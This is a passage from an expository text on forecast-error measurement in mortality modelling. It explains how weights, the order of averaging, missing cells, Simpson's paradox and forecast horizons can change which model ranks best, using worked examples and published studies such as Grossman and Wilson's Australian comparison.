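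Researchers still use the MAPE of log rates. Barigou, Patten and Zhou (2025), in *Mortality Modeling and Forecasting with the Actuaries Climate Index*, forecast monthly death rates for people aged 40 to 84 in six regions of the US. For a seasonal Lee-Carter model, they report a MAPE of 0.011, or 1.1%. The MAE of the log rates is 0.051, so a typical forecast missed the death rate itself by about 5%. At an age with a death rate of 0.01, writing the rates per 1,000 people would double the percentage error in the log rate without changing the forecast.

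The choice of error measure changes one comparison in the paper's results, although the margin is tiny. A model with smooth curves fitted by age and gender has a lower MAPE than the seasonal Lee-Carter model (0.01106 against 0.01109), but a higher MAE (0.0516 against 0.0514) and RMSE (0.071 against 0.069). The paper's most accurate baseline model is the same on all three measures.

### Ages with no deaths

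Log errors are undefined at ages where nobody died. Errors in the rates themselves can still be calculated there, but they give young ages almost no weight. Researchers who use logs can handle the zeros in several ways, all with drawbacks.

Santolino left out every calendar year in which any age from 0 to 100 had no deaths. Most countries had at least one such year in the past sixty and were excluded from the study. The results therefore come only from fairly large populations and may not hold for small ones, where chance affects the recorded rates more.

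Leaving out only the affected ages keeps more data but causes the same bias as with percentage errors. The ten-year-olds from the last section average 2.3 deaths in the years with at least one death, so the correct forecast of two looks too low.

Clark's comparison of the flow-field method with a reconstruction of the United Nations procedure probably lost some data in this way. The 9,507 tests would have produced 1.92 million errors if each had covered 101 ages and both sexes. Clark scored the 1.66 million available for both methods, and the missing 13% presumably includes ages with no deaths.

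A single year without deaths at some age also breaks the Lee-Carter model itself, because it makes a(x) minus infinity. Clark reports that the R package behind the United Nations forecasts can have this problem at young ages when used with single-year data. For the flow-field method, Clark instead pools years with few deaths, dividing their total deaths by their total person-years.

Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every count before taking logs. Adding 1 to death rates would be a mistake, because ln(1 + m) is almost equal to m when m is small, so the log error would be close to an ordinary error in rates. The method works with counts, but the error again depends on the constant. If the forecast is two deaths and nobody dies, the log error is 1.10 after adding 1 and 3.04 after adding 0.1.

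Even when every age has some deaths, taking logs exaggerates chance variation at ages with few deaths. The next table shows the typical error of a forecast that gets the underlying death rate exactly right, assuming deaths follow a Poisson distribution.

| Expected deaths | Error in deaths | Error in square roots | Error in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

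Errors in deaths are 20 times as large at the age with more deaths, and log errors are 20 times as large at the age with fewer. Taking square roots of the deaths makes the errors equal at both ages, and it also works when there are no deaths. Bosse and colleagues explain that the square root suits data whose variance is proportional to the mean, as in a Poisson distribution, while the logarithm suits data whose standard deviation is proportional to the mean. In mortality forecasts, chance variation fits the first description, and errors in the trend are closer to the second. The log scale therefore makes more sense for large populations and long horizons, where most of the error comes from the trend.

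The Poisson deviance is another way to score counts that include zeros. For D actual deaths and a forecast of F, it is

2 × [D ln(D/F) − (D − F)]

If nobody dies, the first term is zero and the deviance is 2F, so a forecast of two deaths scores 4. If D is above zero and the log error is small, the deviance is approximately the squared log error multiplied by D, the number of deaths. *Forecasting sub-population mortality using credibility theory* (2025) reports the deviance and the MSE for separate age brackets in simulated populations.

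### Choosing the weights explicitly

Instead of accepting the weights that come with a scale, a researcher can choose them. If e(x) is the error at age x and w(x) is its weight, the weighted MAE is

Σ w(x)·|e(x)| / Σ w(x)

Clark chose the survivor weights, reasoning that errors matter more at ages where more people are alive. The proportions come from the actual data rather than the forecasts, so the weights are the same for both methods.

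Survivor weights reduce the influence of old age. In a low-mortality country, nearly everyone survives to 50, so all ages up to then count almost equally, while ages above 90 hardly count. The flow-field method's weighted MAE ranged from 0.68 at ages 1–14 to 0.11 at ages 90–100, so weighting by survivors raised its overall MAE from 0.355 to 0.424. It also raised the United Nations reconstruction's MAE from 0.969 to 1.143.

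The weights did not change which method ranked first, because the flow-field method had smaller errors in every age band. Weights can reverse a ranking only if each model is more accurate than the other at some ages.

*Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)* also uses survivor weights and finds the largest errors at ages 5 to 14, with an RMSE of 0.549 in log rates, compared with 0.120 at ages 70 and over. It attributes the low errors at older ages to mortality improvements that follow similar paths in different countries. Chance probably also adds to the errors at ages 5 to 14, because so few people die at those ages.

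Weighting errors by deaths emphasizes old age, when most people die. Scoring forecasts of the number of deaths has a similar effect. *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) compares six models in this way and finds relatively small differences between them at younger ages. The paper attributes this mainly to mortality varying less with the seasons at those ages, but errors measured in deaths are also small when few people die.

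The total absolute error divided by the total of the actual values, mentioned at the end of the last section, equals a MAPE in which each percentage error has the actual value as its weight:

Σ yᵢ · (|yᵢ − fᵢ| / yᵢ) / Σ yᵢ = Σ |yᵢ − fᵢ| / Σ yᵢ

The actual values cancel, so one zero no longer makes the result infinite. The total of the actual values is the same for every model, so this measure ranks models in the same order as the MAE. If y is the number of deaths, the ages at which most people die count the most, but if y is the death rate, the very oldest ages do, even if hardly anyone reaches them.

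To compare these weights, suppose the death rate is 0.001 at age 30 and 0.1 at an age in the late eighties. Model A's forecast is off by 50% at the younger age and 2% at the older one, while model B's is off by 5% and 20%.

A's absolute errors are 0.0005 and 0.002, so its MAE is 0.00125. B's are 0.00005 and 0.02, so its MAE is 0.010, eight times as large. But B is far more accurate by the MAPE, which is 12.5% for B and 26% for A.

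If the younger age has a share s of the total weight, A's weighted percentage error is 50s + 2(1 − s) and B's is 5s + 20(1 − s). The two errors are equal when s is 2/7, or about 29%. A is more accurate when s is smaller than this, and B is more accurate when s is larger.

The next table applies five sets of weights. It assumes that 98% of newborns survive to the younger age, when remaining life expectancy is 45 years, and 40% to the older age, when it is 6 years.

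| Weights | Share of the younger age | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 71% | 36.1% | 9.3% |
| Equal (ordinary MAPE) | 50% | 26.0% | 12.5% |
| Years of life lost | 16% | 9.5% | 17.7% |
| Deaths (survivors × death rate) | 2.4% | 3.1% | 19.6% |
| Death rates (total error ÷ total actual) | 1.0% | 2.5% | 19.9% |

Weighting by years of life lost approximates the effect of each error on life expectancy, except that errors of opposite sign cannot cancel. Weighting by deaths gives nearly the same result here as weighting by death rates, but the two would differ more in a young population. If there were 50 times as many 30-year-olds as people at the older age, 30-year-olds would account for a third of the deaths, and model B would be more accurate.

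## Averaging over ages or over years: when the better model changes

Researchers have to choose how much each age should count and whether to average over ages or years first. The order makes no difference to a plain average of a complete error table. It can change which model looks better if researchers compare the averages for separate ages or years, if they transform the first set of averages before averaging again, or if the table has gaps.

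### When the order makes no difference

Call each combination of an age and a year a cell, and let L(x,t) be the loss in that cell, meaning whatever the measure averages, such as the squared error for the MSE. With m ages and n years, averaging over years first and then over ages gives

(1/m) Σₓ [(1/n) Σₜ L(x,t)] = (1/mn) Σₓ Σₜ L(x,t)

Averaging over ages first and then over years gives

(1/n) Σₜ [(1/m) Σₓ L(x,t)] = (1/mn) Σₓ Σₜ L(x,t)

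Averaging over ages and then years gives the same ME, MAE, MSE, MPE and MAPE as averaging over years and then ages, because both divide the sum of the same mn numbers by mn. The RMSE is also the same in either order if the square root comes last. Explicit age weights don't change this as long as they are the same in every year.

The proof holds only if the table is complete. Suppose there are two ages and two years, and data for the older age are missing in the second year. Model A has a loss of 1 at the younger age in both years and 4 at the older age in the first year, while model B has a loss of 2.2 in all three cells.

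| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over years, then over ages | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Average over ages, then over years | 1.75 | 2.2 |
| Average of the three cells | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The older age has only one cell, which gets half the total weight in the first row, a quarter in the second and a third in the last. B is better in the first row and A in the other two.

Software can create such gaps without the user noticing. Hyndman's function compare.demogdata, described earlier, gives an infinite MAPE for any age with no deaths in some year. When it calculates the integrated percentage error for that year, however, it leaves out that age and draws a curve through the neighbouring ages.

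### Better at most ages, worse in most years

Even with a complete table, the averages by age and by year can favour different models. In the next example, model B has a loss of 2 in every cell and model A has these losses:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average for the age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First age | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Second age | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Third age | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
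| Average for the year | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1 | 1.89 |

A is better at two of the three ages, but B is better in two of the three years. Overall, A is better, with an average of 1.89 against 2.

The comparisons by age and by year disagree because counting wins ignores the size of each margin. By age, A is ahead by 0.33 twice and behind by 0.33 once. By year, it is behind by 0.33 twice and ahead by 1 once. Both sets of margins necessarily average 0.11 in A's favour.

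In a complete table with equal weights, A cannot have a lower average loss than B at every age and a higher one in every year. Let D(x,t) be A's loss minus B's at age x in year t. If A has the lower average loss at every age, the average of D is negative at every age, so its average over the whole table is also negative. If A also had the higher average loss in every year, that same overall average would have to be positive, which is a contradiction.

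A model that is better at every age must therefore be better in at least one year, but possibly in only one. Suppose A's loss is higher than B's by 1 at every age in 19 years and lower by 20 at every age in the twentieth. Averaged over the 20 years, A is better at every age by (20 − 19)/20, or 0.05, even though it is worse in 19 of those years.

An epidemic could produce this pattern, because it can raise death rates at many ages at once. If one unusual year decided the result at every age, a paper reporting that its model was more accurate at all 101 ages offers little more than one piece of evidence. Likewise, one badly forecast age may be the reason a model is better in every year.

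### Steps between the two averages

The order can also matter when researchers do something else to the numbers after the first average. Absolute values are the simplest case. Suppose two models have these errors:

| | Model A, year 1 | Model A, year 2 | Model B, year 1 | Model B, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger age | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Older age | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Both models have an ME of 0, an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4. Averaging over ages makes A look unbiased and B biased, because A's mean error is 0 in each year, while B's is 2 in the first year and −2 in the second. Averaging over years reverses this, because A's mean errors are 2 and −2 at the two ages, while B's are both 0.

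The researcher can then rank the models by averaging the absolute values of these mean errors. For the yearly mean errors, this average is 0 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks first, but for the mean errors by age it is 2 for A and 0 for B, so B ranks first.

Model A has the wrong age pattern, like the original Lee-Carter forecasts that were too low at young ages and too high at old ages. Model B has the right age pattern but misses changes in the overall level of mortality. Life expectancy combines the ages within each year first, so testing forecasts on it favours models like A.

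*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, includes a measure that would favour B. The measure averages the errors over time at each place, squares these averages, averages the squares over places and takes the square root. Applied to ages instead of places, it gives 2 for A and 0 for B. It picks up errors that persist in one place but misses errors that occur everywhere at once and later reverse.

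Taking square roots can also change the ranking. Suppose that in both years model A is exactly right at the younger age and off by 4 at the older age, while model B is exactly right at both ages in the first year and off by 4 at both in the second.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the RMSEs for each age | 2 | 2.83 |
| Average of the RMSEs for each year | 2.83 | 2 |
| RMSE of the whole table | 2.83 | 2.83 |

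The reason is that, for groups of equal size,

(RMSE of the whole table)² = (average of the groups' RMSEs)² + variance of the groups' RMSEs

The average of the RMSEs is therefore lower than the overall RMSE whenever the groups' RMSEs differ, and the gap grows as they become more unequal. Averaging RMSEs by age favours a model whose errors are concentrated at a few ages, and averaging by year favours one whose errors are concentrated in a few years.

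Weather researchers use both versions of the RMSE. The first WeatherBench took the root for each date and then averaged over dates, while *WeatherBench 2* averages the squared errors over dates and then takes the root. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) also takes the root last, but *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) still averages one RMSE per forecast. *WeatherBench 2* found that the two versions differed by less than 2% on average.

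The difference is probably small because each of those RMSEs covers the whole globe and so varies little from date to date. RMSEs vary far more between ages. Those for the five age groups in *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)* average 0.341, but averaging their squares with equal weight and then taking the root gives 0.376, which is 10% higher. In its overall figures, *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* avoids the problem by adding up the squared errors of all age groups before taking the root.

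Hewamalage and colleagues note that researchers can summarise errors in either order and use a different kind of average at each stage. The order matters a great deal when one of those averages is a median. Suppose model A's absolute errors are 1 at every age in two years and 10 at every age in a third, while model B's are always 3. The median over years ignores A's bad year, so it is 1 at every age and A looks three times as accurate as B. If the researcher takes the median over ages instead, the bad year still counts. A's yearly medians are then 1, 1 and 10, which have a mean of 4, so B looks better.

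Geometric means are even more sensitive to a single good result. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a model with zero error on one series has a geometric mean error of zero, however badly it does on the others.

Counting wins has the problem shown in the three-by-three example, where A won by age and B by year. Some researchers therefore report a count alongside an average. *Generalized survival energy models with exogenous covariates for mortality prediction* (2026) gives the RMSE of four models over 600 predictions for each sex and the number of times each model had the smallest error. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, reports the share of comparisons that each model wins. It adds a second score based on the size of the errors because the share of wins does not show how large the differences are and changes when new models are added to the benchmark.

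Ratios of totals can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that, for the two models at the end of the last section, the percentage errors and death rates at each age are the same every year. A researcher could then average the weighted percentage error in two ways. Dividing the total absolute error by the total of the actual rates within each year, then averaging over years, puts A far ahead (2.5% against 19.9%). Dividing the totals within each age, then averaging over ages, gives the same result as the ordinary MAPE in this case and puts B ahead (12.5% against 26%).

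### Simpson's paradox

So far, both models have forecast the same cells. If they forecast different cells, one model can be better at every age and still be worse overall. Suppose model A forecasts 10 cells at young ages and 90 at old ages, while model B forecasts 90 at young ages and 10 at old ages.

| | Model A: cells | Model A: MAE | Model B: cells | Model B: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young ages | 10 | 1 | 90 | 2 |
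| Old ages | 90 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| All cells | 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 2.4 |

In this example, A's MAE is 1 lower than B's at both young and old ages but almost twice B's overall, because most of A's forecasts are for the ages that are harder to forecast.

This is Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Colin Blyth gave it that name in 1972, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. Demographers know it from crude death rates, which can be higher in a healthy country than in an unhealthy one if the healthy country has a larger share of old people.

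The difference between the two averages has a part due to accuracy and a part due to coverage. Let w_A(x) and w_B(x) be the shares of each model's cells at age x, and let L_A(x) and L_B(x) be the average losses there. Then

average for A − average for B = Σ w_A(x)·[L_A(x) − L_B(x)] + Σ [w_A(x) − w_B(x)]·L_B(x)

In the example, the first sum is −1, because A is more accurate by 1 everywhere. The second is −0.8 × 2 + 0.8 × 6, or 3.2. The two add up to the observed difference of 2.2.

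If the two models have the same weights, the second sum is zero, and a model that is better at every age must also be better overall. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) makes the same point about medical treatments and calls the paradox "mathematically impossible within a fair comparison".

Mortality researchers can easily end up averaging over different cells. Some models are designed only for older ages. One study may drop the cells with no deaths, most of which are at young ages, while another replaces the zeros with estimates. A model may also fail to produce forecasts for small populations. The risk is greatest when someone compares averages from two papers, because each may have used its own ages, years and rules for missing data.

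Coverage matters most when cells differ more than models do. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) tested seven language models on questions about future events. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in scores, and differences between models for only 0.5%. With so few models, the second figure is uncertain, and the paper does not treat the result as a general rule. When scores vary this way, a small difference in coverage could outweigh a real difference in accuracy.

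### Making the comparison fair

The simplest remedy is to score every model only on the cells that all the models cover, as Clark did in comparing the flow-field method with the reconstructed United Nations procedure. This discards data, and adding one model with poor coverage can shrink the common set. When a model fails on a task, *fev-bench* instead gives it the score of a simple baseline method. This keeps the table complete, and failing on a hard case improves a model's average only if the model would have done worse than the baseline.

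Another option is to compare the models in pairs, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2020) does in slides on missing forecasts. For each pair, it divides one model's average score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both made. A model's final score is the geometric mean of its ratios. However, the ratios may be inconsistent. Model A could have half of B's error on the cells they share, and B half of C's, without A having a quarter of C's. The Hub says only that it hopes the ratios will be roughly consistent.

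Researchers can also adjust for how hard each cell is. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) takes each system's score on a question, subtracts the average score of the systems that answered it, and then averages over questions. The adjusted score depends on which systems answered, so a mediocre system can look good on questions that only weaker ones attempted.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe a more elaborate adjustment. Their benchmark, ForecastBench, originally ranked people and language models by a plain average of their scores, which stopped working once they were answering different questions. For questions generated from data series, it now estimates one effect for each forecaster and one for each question:

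loss = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the next step is to subtract each question's estimated difficulty from the raw score and add back the average difficulty.

With young and old ages in place of questions, this model fits the Simpson's paradox example exactly. Old age adds 4 to the loss and model B adds 1, so A is better by 1 whichever ages each model covers. But the method assumes that a hard cell is equally hard for every model. A mortality model that is good at young ages and poor at old ages breaks this assumption, and the estimated difference between two such models will again depend on which ages they cover. The estimates are also less certain when forecasters have few questions in common. When Bastani and colleagues compared GPT-4.5 with a group of expert human forecasters, the two had no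 questions in common, so the comparison depended entirely on other models that linked them.

### A reference that ignores the groups

Pooling can mislead even when there is only one model. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where the best possible weather forecast is each island's usual climate. Under a sensible measure, such forecasts should show no skill.

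Suppose the temperature is above zero on 90% of days on one island and 10% on another, and forecasters always give these probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the temperature is above zero, 0 if not). On each island it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A reference forecast that uses the island's own long-run frequency also scores 0.09, so the skill is 1 − 0.09/0.09, or zero. But if a researcher pools the islands, the temperature is above zero on half of all days, so the reference forecast becomes 50% and its Brier score 0.25. The skill is then 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 64%.

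Hamill and Juras recommend analysing places with different climates separately. If a single number is needed, they suggest calculating the skill for each place and then averaging. Harbord (2015) adds in *Spurious skill?* that pooling can change the sign of a skill measure as well as its size.

This problem is especially serious for mortality tables, because ages differ far more than most climates do. Suppose log death rates have a standard deviation of 2 across ages. A forecast with an RMSE of 0.3, which typically misses the death rate by about 30%, still accounts for 98% of the variance in the table. Halving the RMSE raises this only to 99%. Most of the apparent success comes from predicting higher death rates for old people than for children. A fairer comparison is with a forecast that repeats each age's own past average, as in Santolino's explanation ratio.

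### Choosing cells by their outcome

Scoring every model on the same cells prevents Simpson's paradox, but the choice of cells can still favour one model. Choosing cells in advance, for example by restricting a study to ages over 60, changes only the question being asked, while choosing them by their observed outcomes also changes which forecasts do best.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme events can discredit good forecasters. Someone who always predicts a disaster will do well when one happens, and the false alarms will never count.

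Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found this effect in real forecasts. Using forecasts started at 708 times in 2022, they compared three AI weather models with a physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at the same places and times. The physics-based model tended to have the lowest squared error when they counted only cases in which a record was broken, but the AI models generally did better on measures that emphasise extremes and also count false alarms.

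The AI models predicted too few records, so most of their error came from missing them. The physics-based model predicted records more often, and its errors were mostly false alarms. Suppose the forecast and the actual temperature are each one degree from the record, on opposite sides. Under the squared error restricted to actual records, a miss adds 4 to the total error and a false alarm adds nothing. Under one alternative, a weighted squared error, a miss adds 1 and a false alarm adds 3. Biegert and colleagues suggest that such differences help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether AI models can forecast extremes.

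Dropping cells with no deaths also selects data by outcome and, as described earlier, favours models that forecast high rates at young ages. Leaving out epidemic years after the fact favours models that forecast low rates, because most forecasts for those years were too low.

### What the averages by age and by year reveal

The averages by age, or age profile, show which age groups a model forecasts badly. *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data* (2025) adds a machine-learning step to the Li-Lee model, a version of Lee-Carter for several populations. The new model was the most accurate in all three age groups between 15 and 84, but at ages 85 and over the Li-Lee model was more accurate at 11 of 12 horizons. The paper suggests that deaths in the oldest group follow smoother seasonal cycles, which the simpler model already captures. Averages by year would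 not show this difference, which matters to an insurer with many very old customers.

An age profile also lets readers apply their own age weights to the MAE or MSE. But it doesn't show when the errors happened, and a model's good results may come from a single year.

The averages by year, or year profile, show whether errors grow steadily or jump during an epidemic, and whether one model's lead depends on a short period. If the profile uses mean errors, positive and negative errors at different ages can cancel and be hidden. MAEs avoid this, but a large error at one age can give the same MAE as moderate errors at many ages.

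Publishing both profiles, with the ME and the MAE in each, reveals most of these problems. The ME alone is not enough, even in both directions:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger age | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Older age | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every average is zero even though every forecast is off by 2. Averages can similarly hide errors when people born in certain years have unusually high or low mortality. These people are a year older each year, so the errors run diagonally across the table, and each average by age or year includes only a few of these errors.

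The MAE is 2 for every row and column of this small table, which shows that the forecast has errors but not how they are patterned. A researcher has to plot the whole table to see the pattern, using colours for the size and sign of each error. Clark does this with age on one axis and horizon on the other. The reconstructed United Nations forecasts had death rates too low at young ages and too high at old ages, while the flow-field method's errors showed no clear pattern by age or horizon.

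## Averaging over forecast horizons and starting years

An average over years can mix short-range forecasts with long-range ones. If every forecast starts from 1985, the only forecast for 2000 is made 15 years ahead. A large error for 2000 could be due to the long horizon or to 2000 being a hard year to forecast. Repeating the test from several starting years helps separate these two causes.

In *A Practitioner-Oriented Evaluation of Mortality Forecasting Methods*, Grossman and Wilson (2025) did this for Australia, starting from 1950, 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990. The table shows the errors, in years, in one method's forecasts of men's life expectancy at birth. The method extends the past trend at each age. The year forecast is in brackets.

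| Starting year | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0.06 (1960) | 1.68 (1970) | 0.92 (1980) |
| 1960 | 1.68 (1970) | 0.71 (1980) | 2.51 (1990) |
| 1970 | 2.42 (1980) | 4.31 (1990) | 6.43 (2000) |
| 1980 | 1.84 (1990) | 3.68 (2000) | 5.47 (2010) |
| 1990 | 1.15 (2000) | 1.97 (2010) | 1.96 (2020) |

Errors mostly grow from left to right, but the forecast of 1980 made in 1970 was worse than those made in 1950 and 1960. A forecaster starting in 1970 had just seen Australian men's life expectancy fall from 67.95 to 67.43 years during the 1960s, but it then rose by 3.66 years in the 1970s.

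Repeated tests cannot fully separate the effects of the starting year, the horizon and the year being forecast, because the year being forecast always equals the starting year plus the horizon. Suppose errors 30 years ahead shrink as the starting year gets later. The later forecasts may have had more data to learn from (70 years for those from 1990, against 30 for those from 1950), or the years they covered may have been easier to forecast. The errors alone cannot show which explanation is right.

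Overlapping tests also give calendar years unequal weight. With these five starting years and a maximum horizon of 30 years, each year from 1971 to 2000 counts three times, while each year in the 1950s and 2010s counts once. Those three decades therefore account for 60% of the errors in an overall average.

### Why long horizons dominate

In a Lee-Carter forecast, the random yearly shocks to the index k accumulate over the horizon, and so does any mistake in its average yearly change, d. If the shocks are independent with variance σ², and the estimate of d is wrong by δ, then

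MSE after h years = hσ² + h²δ²

Suppose life expectancy behaves like this, with shocks of 0.2 years and a trend that is wrong by 0.1 years per year. The wrong trend accounts for 20% of the MSE one year ahead and 88% of it 30 years ahead.

As Clements and Hendry explain in *Multi-Step Estimation for Forecasting* (2008), the part of the MSE due to future shocks levels off at longer horizons if the series tends to return to a stable level. Death rates have trended downwards for a century, so forecasters can't assume the same of mortality forecasts.

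The next table shows how much the first and last ten years contribute to the average error of a 30-year forecast.

| Source of error | MAE, years 1–10 | MAE, years 21–30 | MSE, years 1–10 | MSE, years 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shocks only | 20% | 45% | 12% | 55% |
| Wrong trend only | 12% | 55% | 4% | 70% |

The length of the test can therefore decide which model looks better. Suppose model A's forecasts of life expectancy are always 0.5 years too low because they start from the wrong level. Model B starts from the right level, but its forecasts fall another 0.05 years below the actual values each year. B is more accurate for the first nine years, the two tie in year ten, and A is more accurate after that. Over the whole test, B has the lower MAE if the test lasts less than 19 years, and A does if it lasts longer. A has the lower MSE in any test of 17 years or more.

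Testing at a single horizon avoids this mixture but can mislead in another way. One of Grossman and Wilson's models, starting from 1950, missed men's life expectancy by 2.59 years in 1970 but by only 0.02 years in 1980. The forecast had kept rising while actual life expectancy stood still, and actual life expectancy then caught up during the 1970s.

### Unusual years

In many countries, the pandemic raised death rates sharply in 2020. If all the forecasts start from 2010, that makes forecasting ten years ahead look unusually hard. Starting a new forecast every year distorts the comparison between horizons less, because 2020 then enters the average for each horizon once. It still raises the average error at every horizon, and forecasts that start from 2020 may carry its high death rates into later years.

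In Grossman and Wilson's study, each average for forecasts 30 years ahead covers only five years, one of which is 2020. Their averages over all horizons cover 150 combinations of starting year and horizon, one of which is for 2020. The risk of the pandemic distorting the results was smaller in Australia than elsewhere, since men's life expectancy was still 1.8 years higher in 2020 than in 2010. In a harder-hit country, the same study design could make the pandemic's effect look like the effect of a long horizon.

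### Twelve methods, four horizons

Grossman and Wilson tested nine models and three averages of models. They used death rates from 1921 onwards for ages 0 to 104, with everyone aged 105 or over in one group. Four of the models are versions of Lee-Carter: the original, the original with an automatically chosen fitting period, Booth-Maindonald-Smith, and the Poisson version. The other five are:

- The age-period-cohort model adds an effect for each age, each year and each year of birth to give the log death rate. Apart from the birth-year effects, all ages improve at the same pace.
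- The Cairns-Blake-Dowd model makes the probability of death, on a logistic scale, a straight line in age. Its level and slope change over time. Its designers intended it for ages over 60.
- The Plat model has an average rate for each age, birth-year effects and three indices, one of which affects only younger ages.
- The coherent functional model extends Hyndman-Ullah by forecasting men's and women's rates together, so that they do not drift apart.
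- The extrapolative model, which produced the errors in the first table, also smooths the trends across ages and keeps men's rates at least as high as women's.

The table below gives the MAE of men's death rates, averaged over all ages and the five starting years.

| Method | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-period-cohort | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| Plat | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
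| Extrapolative | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Coherent functional | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| Cairns-Blake-Dowd | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| Lee-Carter, Poisson | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Lee-Carter, automatic period | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.094 |
| Booth-Maindonald-Smith | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.072 | 0.117 |
| Lee-Carter, original | 0.028 | 0.053 | 0.090 | 0.144 |
| Average of Lee-Carter, Booth-Maindonald-Smith and coherent | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.101 |
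| Average of Poisson Lee-Carter, age-period-cohort and Plat | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| Average of five different models | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

The coherent functional model is the best single model one year ahead, but 30 years ahead its error is nearly three times that of the age-period-cohort model. The Cairns-Blake-Dowd model ranks last at one year, ties for first among the single models at ten years, and ranks fifth at 30.

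According to Clements and Hendry, MSE rankings can change with the horizon only if the models are misspecified, provided there is plenty of data. Every mortality model is misspecified to some degree, so forecasters should expect such changes. Kessy, Sherris and colleagues take advantage of them by combining mortality models and weighting the models separately for each horizon.

### The influence of the 1950 and 1960 forecasts

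The averages for 30 years ahead depend heavily on the two earliest starting years.

| Model | From 1950 and 1960 | From 1970, 1980 and 1990 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-period-cohort | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Plat | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Extrapolative | 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| Coherent functional | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| Cairns-Blake-Dowd | 0.074 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Lee-Carter, Poisson | 0.180 | 0.033 | 0.092 |
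| Lee-Carter, automatic period | 0.199 | 0.025 | 0.094 |
| Booth-Maindonald-Smith | 0.214 | 0.052 | 0.117 |
| Lee-Carter, original | 0.228 | 0.089 | 0.144 |

The forecasts from 1950 and 1960 account for 75% of the coherent functional model's total error. Without them, the gap between it and the age-period-cohort model shrinks from 0.033 to 0.004, and the extrapolative model matches the age-period-cohort model. The Cairns-Blake-Dowd model, which beats two versions of Lee-Carter over all five starting years, does worse than both when 1950 and 1960 are excluded. In the forecasts from 1990 alone, the Plat model ranks seventh of the nine models.

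The later starting years are probably the better guide for choosing a model today, because the models had more data and the period is closer to the present. But there are only three such years, and their 30-year test periods overlap.

Errors in forecast life expectancy depend on the starting year. For each of the nine models, the forecasts from 1970 and 1980 account for between 54% and 75% of the total error in men's life expectancy 30 years ahead, compared with 40% if every starting year contributed equally. The age-period-cohort model is the most accurate from every starting year except 1950, when it is second from last.

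### Why death rates and life expectancy disagree

Grossman and Wilson also measured errors in the total number of deaths. They used each model's death rates in a population projection with actual births and migration, then compared the projected deaths with recorded deaths. The next table gives average absolute errors over all 30 years and five starting years.

| Model | Men's death rates | Men's life expectancy | Women's life expectancy | Total deaths, both sexes |
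|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-period-cohort | 0.019 | 1.43 years | 1.13 years | 5.7% |
| Plat | 0.019 | 2.46 years | 0.89 years | 10.4% |
| Extrapolative | 0.022 | 1.83 years | 1.05 years | 8.2% |
| Cairns-Blake-Dowd | 0.029 | 2.71 years | 2.56 years | 18.5% |
| Coherent functional | 0.032 | 1.98 years | 2.25 years | 11.1% |
| Lee-Carter, Poisson | 0.049 | 2.42 years | 1.29 years | 11.2% |
| Lee-Carter, automatic period | 0.053 | 2.27 years | 1.07 years | 9.5% |
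| Booth-Maindonald-Smith | 0.061 | 2.01 years | 1.07 years | 8.9% |
| Lee-Carter, original | 0.078 | 2.14 years | 1.17 years | 10.0% |

For men, the Plat model has the lowest cumulative error in death rates of all twelve methods (0.555, against 0.565 for the age-period-cohort model), but the second highest in life expectancy. The Cairns-Blake-Dowd model has a lower error than every version of Lee-Carter on men's death rates, but the highest error of all the methods on the other three measures.

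The errors by age in Grossman and Wilson's online appendix explain both reversals. In forecasts thirty years ahead, the original Lee-Carter model misses men's death rates by 1.4 to 3.5 in each of the five oldest age groups, from age 101 up. The researchers had capped the actual rates at 1, so these forecasts were far too high. The five groups account for 80% of the model's total error over 106 age groups.

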